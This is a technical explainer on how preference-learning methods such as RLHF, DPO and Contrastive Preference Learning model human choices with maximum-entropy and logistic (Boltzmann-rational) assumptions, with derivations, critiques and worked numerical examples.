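# Maximum-entropy assumptions in preference learning and how well they fit human choices

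## What do preference-learning methods assume about how people choose?

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. For example, most people can tell which of two emails is more polite, though hardly any could write a formula for politeness. Engineers have used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, to make language models summarise news articles, and to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three kinds of training that developers give a language model after its initial training on text. The other two are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly shapes style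 and other qualities that are hard to measure.

When a person clicks on the better of two drafts, they don't say why, so a method that learns from the click must assume how it depends on what the person values. The most common assumption is that people choose with some randomness, and that the better an option is, the more the odds favour it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) train a model on such clicks without first building a separate model of the person's values. Both methods assume this kind of random choice and add a second assumption about the form of the best policy.

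### The basic terms

A comparison is a record that a person preferred one answer, or one stretch of behaviour, to another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair.

A reward is a number meant to measure how good an answer or action is to the person, such as 2 for a clear summary and 0.5 for a muddled one. Nobody observes the reward, so Christiano's team treated it as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and their algorithm inferred it from the clicks.

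A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model or agent picks each answer or action. For example, a model that answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, and "no" otherwise, has the policy (0.9, 0.1). The reference policy is the model's policy before preference training. In this example it is (0.5, 0.5), so both answers were equally likely.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across answers. The formula is −Σ π(y) log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y. With natural logarithms, the (0.5, 0.5) model has an entropy of 0.693, the (0.9, 0.1) model has 0.325, and a model that always gives the same answer has zero.

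The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], measures how far a policy π has moved from its reference π_ref. It is zero if the policy has not changed and 0.368 if the policy moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). In this example, the divergence equals the drop in entropy, from 0.693 to 0.325. This holds whenever the reference is uniform, so penalizing divergence from a uniform reference has the same effect as rewarding entropy.

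### The logistic choice rule

People who compare model outputs often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Picking the best of four short texts is harder. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this themselves for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste. Either way, the data contradict a rule that everyone always picks the option with the higher reward.

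The logistic choice rule allows for the disagreement by making choice a matter of probability. For two options A and B with rewards r_A and r_B,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/s)).

The number s is the annotator noise scale, which sets how large a reward gap must be before a person chooses reliably. The rule is equivalent to setting the log-odds of choosing A, log(P(A over B)/P(B over A)), equal to the reward gap divided by s. For pairs, the rule is also called the Bradley-Terry model.

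| Reward gap r_A − r_B | Chance of choosing A at s = 1 | Chance of choosing A at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |

With no gap, the person is equally likely to choose either option, however careful or careless they are. At s = 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the better option, and a gap of 3 gives about 20 to 1. Doubling the noise halves the log-odds, so the careless chooser facing a gap of 3 behaves like the careful chooser facing a gap of 1.5.

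Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Neither Elo ratings nor rewards have a natural zero, so adding 100 to every answer's reward changes none of the gaps between rewards and none of the probabilities. Reward also has no natural unit, since doubling both s and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Most methods therefore set s to 1 without comment. Ouyang and colleagues did this, so the differences between their fitted rewards are log-odds.

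With more than two options, the same idea makes the probability of each one proportional to exp(r/s). A person who chooses this way is called "Boltzmann-rational", after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and s = 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Removing the third option doesn't change the ratio between the first two, which stays at about 7.4 to 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea well beyond comparisons. It treats demonstrating a task as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown, and switching a robot off as a choice between doing that and letting it continue.

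The rule assumes that a single score underlies all of a person's choices and that only differences in that score matter. Log-odds therefore add up along a chain of comparisons, so someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) survey preference methods for language models in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They name the reliance on differences and the exclusion of cycles as the model's two key assumptions, and write that people violate both in practice.

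The logistic rule also requires the error rate to approach zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues, whose experiments launched the modern form of the method, did not accept this. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time regardless of the gap, because human raters make some mistakes even when the difference in quality is large. Under that assumption, the chance of choosing A can never exceed 95%, and the bottom entry in the s = 1 column drops from 95% to 91%.

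### From comparisons to a trained model

Engineers can turn a pile of comparisons into a policy by two routes. The older route has two stages, and its usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues supply the standard example. Starting from a language model that had already learned to imitate good answers, they asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They then fitted a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores made the recorded choices as probable as possible under the logistic rule. In the second stage the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored well. A penalty held the model near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise was

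expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The weight λ is the regularisation strength.

The direct route skips the reward model. The engineer trains the policy itself to give the chosen answer more probability, and the rejected answer less, than the reference policy did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO. DPO is attractive in practice because it needs only a loss function like those used in ordinary classification, whereas the two-stage route requires training several large models and sampling from one of them throughout. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download.

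*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extended direct learning from preferences to tasks with many steps, such as moving objects with a simulated robot arm. When learning from camera images, CPL matched the performance of a method based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and used a quarter of the parameters.

The direct route avoids fitting a separate reward model but requires more assumptions. On the two-stage route, an engineer can fit the reward model first and decide afterwards whether to train on it with this penalty, another one or none. The direct route requires that decision first, because a reward can be read off a policy's probabilities only if one already knows what form the best policy for a given reward takes. DPO and CPL both take that form from the maximum-entropy family.

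### A claim about the person and a claim about the policy

A maximum-entropy policy is one that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, or minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With the KL penalty above, its probabilities have the form

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

The exponential is easy to confuse with the choice rule. Suppose two answers have rewards 1 and 0, with λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time, which matches the table's figure for a gap of 1. The table's figure is how often a person picks the better option, whereas the policy's figure is how often the trained model should produce it, given the weight λ that its engineers put on staying close to the reference. Halving λ raises the policy's figure to 88% without changing how the person chooses.

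In practice, a method can also make one of these assumptions without the other. Christiano and colleagues used the logistic rule, with their 10% correction, to infer rewards, and then trained agents to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Where they adjusted an entropy bonus, they did so to keep the agent exploring. Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes Identity Preference Optimization, which keeps the pull towards a reference policy but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The survey lists the preference model and the form of regularisation separately, as choices that a designer can make independently.

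For language models, the maximum-entropy form is an engineering choice. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the model from producing texts on which the reward model's scores are meaningless. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human judges rated only style. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety in the answers. These reasons concern training, so although the penalty may turn out too weak or too strong, no observation of human choices could prove it false.

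In CPL, the same form becomes part of a claim about the rater. Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its regret, which is how much expected reward it gives up compared with acting optimally from the same states. Choices are still Boltzmann-rational, but in negative regret, so people are more likely to prefer behaviour with less regret. CPL's derivation measures regret against the optimal maximum-entropy policy, which is deliberately somewhat random. If a rater instead compares every move with the single best move, the step from scores to the policy's log-probabilities is no longer valid. Data on people could settle whether they judge this way.

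| Method | What the person's choice depends on | Where the maximum-entropy policy comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Reward summed over the clip | Not assumed |
| InstructGPT | Reward of the whole answer | Engineer's penalty, in the second stage |
| DPO | Reward of the whole answer | Engineer's penalty, built into the loss |
| CPL | Regret over the stretch of behaviour | Built into the loss and into the model of the rater |

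### Notation, and the trouble with β

Four symbols keep these quantities apart.

| Symbol | Name | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Annotator noise scale | The person chooses less reliably |
| λ | Regularisation strength | The best policy stays closer to the reference |
| β | DPO coefficient, equal to λ/s | Stands for a larger λ, a smaller s, or both |
| α | Policy temperature in CPL | The best policy is more random |

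The definition of β follows Kruzhilov (2026), whose *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that comparisons can reveal only the ratio λ/s. For example, λ = 0.1 with raters at s = 1 gives the same DPO loss as λ = 0.2 with raters at s = 2, because β is 0.1 in both cases. In CPL, α plays the role that β plays in DPO.

Published papers use β for two different quantities. Ziegler, Ouyang, Rafailov and their colleagues use it for the weight on the KL penalty, which is λ here, so a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. Jeon and colleagues, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it for how rational the person is, which is 1/s here. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the better option. Increasing β therefore flattens an exponential in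 the first usage and sharpens it in the second. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes giving each comparison its own β, calls β a "temperature/inverse-temperature parameter", although the two are reciprocals.

When a paper's text doesn't make clear what β means, you can tell from where β appears in the equations. If it multiplies a reward inside the choice rule, it is 1/s, where s is the noise scale. If it multiplies a KL term, it is λ. If it multiplies the log-ratio of policy to reference inside the DPO loss, it is λ/s, which equals λ only when s is 1.

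## Why model choices as a maximum-entropy distribution?

The exponential formula is older than preference learning. Physicists used it to describe gases, psychologists and economists to model choices between goods, and roboticists to model the routes drivers take, all for different reasons. Some of those reasons concern an observer who knows little about the person choosing, while others concern the person, whose judgement may be noisy or who may find careful thought effortful. Data on choices can refute only the claims about the person.

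### The least committal guess

Suppose an observer knows only how well a person chooses on average. Many probability distributions over the person's choices fit that fact. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed picking the one with the highest entropy, since any other would assume information the observer doesn't have. He called this estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

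Jeon and colleagues applied the principle to a person who does well enough without always doing best. They assume that the person's expected reward equals the reward of the best option minus a shortfall ε. The observer maximises −Σ p log p subject to that condition, with the probabilities summing to one. Write 1/s for the multiplier on the reward condition and μ for the multiplier on the sum. Setting the derivative for each option i to zero gives

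−log p_i − 1 + r_i/s + μ = 0, and therefore p_i ∝ exp(r_i/s).

The rationality coefficient 1/s is the value that satisfies the reward condition, and it falls as ε grows. It is zero when the person does only as well as chance, and negative when they tend to pick the worse options.

With rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and a shortfall of 0.35, all three distributions below meet the condition. The last is the Boltzmann distribution at s = 1.

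| Probabilities of the three options | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, 0%, 12% | 2.65 | 0.36 |
| 82%, 18%, 0% | 2.65 | 0.47 |
| 84%, 11%, 4% | 2.65 | 0.52 |

With only two options, the average reward already determines how often the person picks each one, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. If the rewards are 1 and 0, each mistake reduces the reward by 1, so a person whose average reward is 0.27 below the maximum errs 27% of the time. The logistic rule with s = 1 gives the same error rate. But if the rewards differ by 3 and the average shortfall is still 0.27, the person must err 9% of the time, whereas the logistic rule with s = 1 predicts 5%. The derivation therefore gives no reason to use the same s for all the pairs that DPO and CPL learn from, so doing so is an extra assumption.

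Boltzmann rationality differs from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, although Jeon and colleagues conclude that the two are equivalent. Their derivation replaces a threshold on each choice with a condition on the average reward. Suppose a satisficer accepts any reward of at least 1 and picks at random between the two acceptable options in the example, for an average reward of 2. The Boltzmann distribution with the same average gives the three options probabilities of 58%, 25% and 17%, so it predicts that the satisficer will take the unacceptable option about one time in six, which they never do.

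The Boltzmann distribution is still the right guess for an observer who knows only the average. Jaynes defended his estimates in physics in the same way, as the best the available information allows, whether or not experiments agree with them. This justification is not evidence that people choose randomly according to this distribution.

### Sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, such as a driver's routes, but many rewards can explain the same routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Jaynes's principle to choose among these explanations. Their model must match the drivers' averages for route features such as length, and otherwise be as random as possible.

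Maximising the entropy of whole journeys can distort predictions when the outcomes of actions are random. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which is always open, or a ferry, which runs half the time, and the two are equal on every feature the model tracks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of a whole journey is the entropy of the driver's actions plus the entropy of their outcomes given those actions. A model that maximises this total has the driver choose the ferry two times in three, only because it is unpredictable whether the ferry will run.

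Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this distortion by counting only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent has seen by then:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

Here S_t is the situation at time t and A_t is the action. The driver now takes each route half the time. The general solution works backwards from the last step. For a situation x and an action a,

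Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + expected V(next situation)

V(x) = log Σ_a exp Q(x, a)

π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x)).

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a plain maximum gives the standard algorithm for optimal planning. The model has no separate temperature, so doubling the fitted rewards makes the behaviour less random, just as doubling 1/s would. CPL relies on a policy of this form.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum-entropy predictor has the smallest worst-case log loss of all predictors that use only past information. Log loss is the negative log of the probability given to what actually happened, and the worst case is taken over every pattern of behaviour that matches the observed features. This is a good reason to use the predictor if you want to limit your worst-case loss, but it doesn't show that drivers behave as predicted.

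The guarantee also depends on how one scores forecasts. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives other formulas from other kinds of entropy, each with a worst-case guarantee for its own loss. Tsallis entropy, for instance, can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero, which the exponential never does. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) objects that Ziebart and colleagues never explain why one should take account of the known constraints in time order. Still, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the original justification, defending the method as "the least biased explanation of the data".

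### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on the choices themselves, with no mention of entropy. Take any two menus M and N that both contain the options x and y, and suppose that y has some chance of being chosen from each. Then

P(x from M) / P(y from M) = P(x from N) / P(y from N).

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding tea to a menu may take customers from both coffee and juice, but it must not change the ratio of coffee drinkers to juice drinkers.

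The exponential follows in two steps if every option has some chance of being chosen. The first is to choose a reference option z and define v(x) as the log-odds of choosing x over z. The second is to note that these odds are the same in every menu, so each option's probability must be proportional to exp(v(x)). This doesn't show that v measures how good an option is for the person. We defined v only to reproduce the choices, so calling it a reward requires a further assumption.

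The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that independence of irrelevant alternatives mishandles duplicates. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. The condition keeps the ratio of train to red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so each option gets a third. Train travel therefore falls from 50% to 33%, even though the new bus duplicates the old one. Boltzmann rationality satisfies the condition exactly, so Debreu's objection applies to it. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, incorrectly write that it violates the condition.

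*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* points out that Luce's axiom places no restriction on choices between two options. The product rule does restrict them, by requiring log-odds to add up along a chain of comparisons. Pairwise data can test that rule, but not what happens when a third answer is added. Experiments with larger menus have found violations of Luce's axiom.

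### Noise in the evaluation

Random-utility models assume that a person always picks the option that seems best, but that each option's apparent value is its reward plus an error. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve also known as the extreme-value or double exponential distribution. With s = 1, the chance that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let Δ be the reward gap r_A − r_B, and write u for e^(−x), where x is A's error. Adding up over all the values that x can take, the chance that A seems better is

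∫ exp(−u) × exp(−u e^(−Δ)) du = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

with u running from zero to infinity. This is the logistic rule.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. His curve is close to the logistic one for small gaps. In the table below, its spread is set so that the two curves agree at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Errors with Gumbel noise | Errors with normal noise |
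|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

When two options differ in reward by 5, someone with Gumbel noise picks the worse one about once in 150 comparisons, while someone with normal noise picks it about once in 1,000. A single choice of the worse option at a gap this large is therefore stronger evidence against the assumed rewards under normal noise.

The economists Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification for assuming Gumbel errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that other error distributions can produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the Gumbel when there are two options, but not when there are three. He also derived the Gumbel from a milder requirement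 than Luce's axiom: replacing every option with the same number of copies should not change the probability of choosing each type of option.

### Paying for accuracy

On another account, people make mistakes because avoiding them takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. They assume that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the result's prior probability p, that less probable results take more effort, and that the effort of successive steps adds up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the effort must be proportional to −log p. In the physical analogy, the work needed to squeeze a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box's volume is also proportional to −log p.

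A person who starts with habits q(i) and weighs reward against this cost maximises

expected reward − s × KL(p ‖ q),

and the solution is p(i) ∝ q(i) × exp(r_i/s). This is mathematically the same problem as fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty. Here, though, the reference is the person's habit and s is the price of departing from it.

Habit can outweigh reward. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and s = 1, but the person would choose B 80% of the time from habit alone. With both habit and reward at work, they choose A only 40% of the time. Fitting the plain logistic rule to these choices would wrongly rate B as better by 0.39. The plain rule follows from this account only if the person's habits favor neither option.

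Ortega and Braun note that the same equation can describe either an observer who maximises entropy given an average reward or an agent who maximises reward with a limited capacity to process information. An investigator cannot determine from the equation alone which description fits a particular person.

Matějka and McKay assume that the chooser doesn't yet know how good the options are but can find out with effort. They measure this effort by the expected fall in entropy, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the chooser needs to ask. The optimal strategy has the form above, where s is the utility lost to effort per unit of information. The habit term q(i) is now the overall chance of choosing option i before looking into it, and the chooser sets it optimally given their beliefs and s. If an annotator has no reason to favour either answer before reading, the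 two answers have equal habit terms and the ordinary logistic rule results. If one answer is visibly longer and the annotator expects long answers to be better, that answer has a larger habit term.

Such a chooser also avoids Debreu's objection, because if they know that the two buses always take equally long, they ignore one of them. In other cases, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which no random-utility model allows. These results depend on the entropy-based cost, as Matějka and McKay say. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) also start from an entropic cost, in their case a cost of making choices less random. They link it to normalisation, a computation neuroscientists have found in the brain, and their version relaxes Luce's condition.

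### What the temperature stands for

The same symbol s thus has several meanings.

| Argument | Meaning of s |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, for one choice | How far the person's average reward falls short of the best, as known to the observer |
| Maximum causal entropy | No separate meaning; the size of the fitted rewards sets the randomness |
| Luce's axiom | No separate meaning; the choices fix only r/s |
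| Gumbel noise | Spread of the errors in judging each option |
| Costly thinking | Price of information, in units of reward |

Asking people the same question twice reveals the difference. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A, and each would give the same answer every time. An observer who sees only the total will fit a reward gap of 1 at s = 1, as if each rater chose A with probability 0.73. If raters did choose that way, independently each time, only about 61% would repeat their first answer. The consistent raters all would, and the apparent noise would vanish once the observer recorded who gave which answer. Asking these raters to take more care would not change the split, because they disagree about what is good.

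### A workable default and its critics

The rule has practical advantages even if none of these justifications is true. A single parameter can represent any level of reliability, from choosing at random to always picking the better option. The rule also tolerates contradictory choices. If we assumed that people always pick the better option, one click for A over B and another for B over A would force the two rewards to be equal, and a few thousand clicks might leave no informative reward function at all. Under the logistic rule, a click that conflicts with a reward function makes that function less likely without ruling it out. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the maximum causal entropy model is also a convex problem, so gradient methods reliably find the best fit.

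Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated hovering helicopter. They generated five flawed flights by adding noise to a good controller, then used two methods to try to recover the goal. The method that looked for a reward under which the flights were optimal did badly, because no such reward existed. The controller that was optimal for the maximum causal entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations. However, the flaws were random by design, which suits the model. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also applies the approach to human behaviour, including more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

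Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the rule is useful, but argue that noise is the wrong model for many human errors. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. These errors are systematic, so more data doesn't average them out. If the wording of a question leads 80% of people to choose the worse option, a method that assumes only noise will assign more probability to the wrong answer as it collects more choices.

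One remedy is to build a list of known biases into the model, but the list may be incomplete. Another is to learn the biases along with the rewards, but then the data can't distinguish the two. A reward gap of 1 with s = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of −1 with s = −1, which describes a person who systematically prefers the worse option. The logistic rule avoids the problem only by assuming that s is positive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose constraining the possible errors by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. Such a model would give more weight to a decision made after long thought than to a hasty one.

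Cundy and Filan give a small example of a richer model, in which people choose between familiar plans. Someone crossing a city might choose between plans such as walking or taking a taxi, and may never consider borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. A researcher who assumes they weighed every possible route may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. Modelling choices between whole plans let Cundy and Filan predict much more accurately which page players were trying to reach in Wikispeedia, a game of following links through Wikipedia. Their model still assumes that people choose between plans by the exponential rule, so the gain came from describing the options better.

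Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object most deeply to representing preferences with a single reward. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the matter, but here it might not. The logistic rule can't distinguish this case from a tie because it treats both as a reward gap near zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three stages, in which people judge the options by separate values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then choose. Choice data record only the last stage, and they doubt that such data alone can reveal the other two.

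## How do DPO and contrastive preference learning avoid a reward model?

DPO and CPL use the maximum-entropy formula to work out a reward from a policy, whereas engineers usually use it to work out the best policy from a reward. Both methods treat the policy in training as if it were already the best policy for some reward, and calculate that reward from the policy's probabilities. Training then adjusts the policy until the implied reward predicts the recorded comparisons, so neither method needs a second network for the reward or reinforcement learning to maximise it.

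### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as the two-stage route, expected reward minus the KL penalty. Written out in full for a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

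λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

The formula seems to make training unnecessary, since it gives the best policy directly. But Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write in reply to the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Their way round the problem is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

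r(x,y) = λ log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) is still there, but it is now a term added equally to the reward of every answer to the same prompt. The logistic choice rule depends only on the difference between two rewards. Since the person compares two answers to one prompt, the term cancels:

P(A over B) = logistic(β log[π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β = λ/s. The final step replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person chose answer w and rejected answer l, the loss for that comparison is

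−log logistic(β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)]).

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the reference.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied reward predicted the choice badly. A comparison gets a weight of 0.1 if the implied reward gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of being preferred, and 0.9 if it gave a 10% chance. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

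*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that, for any reward function, some policy implies the same rewards up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the choices nor the best policy, so describing rewards through policies doesn't rule out any of either. However, the proof assumes that the policy can take any form, which isn't true of a real network.

### The odds formula

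Rearranging the choice probability gives a formula for what DPO aims at:

policy odds = reference odds × (human preference odds)^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model writes B four times as often as A, while people prefer A three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, so it writes A in 43% of the cases where it writes one of the two. At β = 0.5, the human odds are squared, so the trained model's odds are 1/4 × 9 = 9/4 and it writes A in 69% of those cases. A β below 1 therefore exaggerates the majority's preference, which affects how varied the model's output is.

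The formula gives the reference odds full weight whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the best policy in this example still favours the answer most people reject. This compromise results from the KL penalty, and two-stage training with the same λ and an accurate reward model has the same 43% as its target.

### From single answers to sequences of actions

DPO's cancellation depends on both answers having the same prompt. Two clips of a robot arm may begin with the arm in different positions, and the value of each movement depends on what the arm can do next. CPL therefore needs a score that accounts for where each clip starts and what can happen afterward.

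Hejna and colleagues take that score from the maximum causal entropy model, with its values Q* for actions and V* for states. They add a discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the policy temperature α. For a state x and an action a, the optimal policy becomes

π*(a|x) = exp((Q*(x,a) − V*(x))/α).

The difference Q* − V* is the optimal advantage A*, which compares taking action a with following the optimal policy from state x. Taking logarithms gives the identity on which CPL rests:

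A*(x,a) = α log π*(a|x).

CPL treats the discounted sum of these advantages over a clip as the clip's negative regret. It assumes that raters choose between two clips by the logistic rule applied to these sums, with s = 1. Substituting the identity gives the loss

−log logistic(α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|x_t) over the chosen clip − α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|x_t) over the rejected clip).

A clip therefore scores well if the policy would probably have taken the actions in it. Training needs only those probabilities, not a reward function, Q* or V*.

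One could instead fit the advantages with a separate network, but its outputs would have to satisfy Σ_a exp(A(x,a)/α) = 1 in every state. Hejna and colleagues call this constraint intractable to enforce, particularly with continuous actions. A policy satisfies it automatically because its probabilities sum to one. For the same reason, any policy that CPL learns is optimal for some reward function, though with little data that may be the wrong reward function.

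DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning. If each clip contains one action and both clips start in the same state, there is no next state and A* is r − V*(x). V*(x) is the same for both clips and cancels, which leaves the logistic rule applied to rewards. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy gives the DPO loss, and V*(x) becomes the λ log Z(x) of the earlier derivation.

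### What CPL's theorem guarantees

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from an unlimited number of comparisons. For example, if two clips differ only in their last action, how often raters prefer each clip determines the difference between the two actions' advantages. Enough such pairs give the differences in advantage between all the actions in a state, and because the action probabilities must sum to one, these differences determine every probability.

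The theorem needs several conditions:

- Raters choose by the logistic rule, and their scores are exactly the maximum-entropy advantages.
- The loss uses the raters' own discount factor. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it would be hard to communicate a discount factor to a rater.
- The comparisons cover every state and action.
- The network can represent the optimal policy.

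Real datasets fail the third condition, so the loss has many minima. Hejna and colleagues give the example of one state with three actions, where raters have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these data perfectly, although the second mostly takes an action nobody has judged. To fix this, they multiply the rejected clip's score by a factor between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of both clips then lowers the loss, so training favours actions that appear in the data. DPO's loss also depends only on differences, so it leaves the probability of unjudged answers undetermined.

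### Entropy in the rater's judgement

Unlike DPO, CPL builds the maximum-entropy form into its model of the rater. CPL assumes that raters judge by a score that depends partly on V*, which includes the entropy bonus.

The structure is easiest to see without discounting and with actions whose outcomes are certain. Adding up the advantages along a clip then gives

total reward + V*(final state) − V*(first state).

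If two clips start in the same state, the last term cancels, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out for ordinary regret. If both clips also run to the end of the task, there is no future value to include, and only the total reward is left. In all other cases the rater's score includes at least one V*, and in CPL each V* includes a bonus for future randomness.

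A small example, derived from these equations for this report, shows how much this can matter. In the first clip, a robot is in a state where one action is good and all others are disastrous, and it takes the good one. In the second, it has four equally good actions and takes one of them.

| | One good action | Four equally good actions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal maximum-entropy probability of the action taken | 1 | 1/4 |
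| CPL score | 0 | −α log 4 |
| Ordinary regret | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, CPL's model predicts that raters prefer the first clip with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A model based on ordinary regret predicts 0.5, because neither robot made a mistake by that measure. The second clip scores lower under CPL because the optimal policy would have chosen at random among the four actions and received an entropy bonus of α log 4. A recording shows only the one action the robot took, and the model counts the missing bonus as regret.

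A small temperature reduces the effect but doesn't remove it in long clips. At α = 0.1, the prediction for a single step is 53%, but over ten such steps without discounting it goes back up to 80%. Hejna and colleagues also describe a version of CPL that measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy. If the reference takes the one good action with certainty and splits its probability evenly over the four, both clips score zero and the difference disappears. If the reference is uniform over the same number of actions in both states, the prediction stays at 80%.

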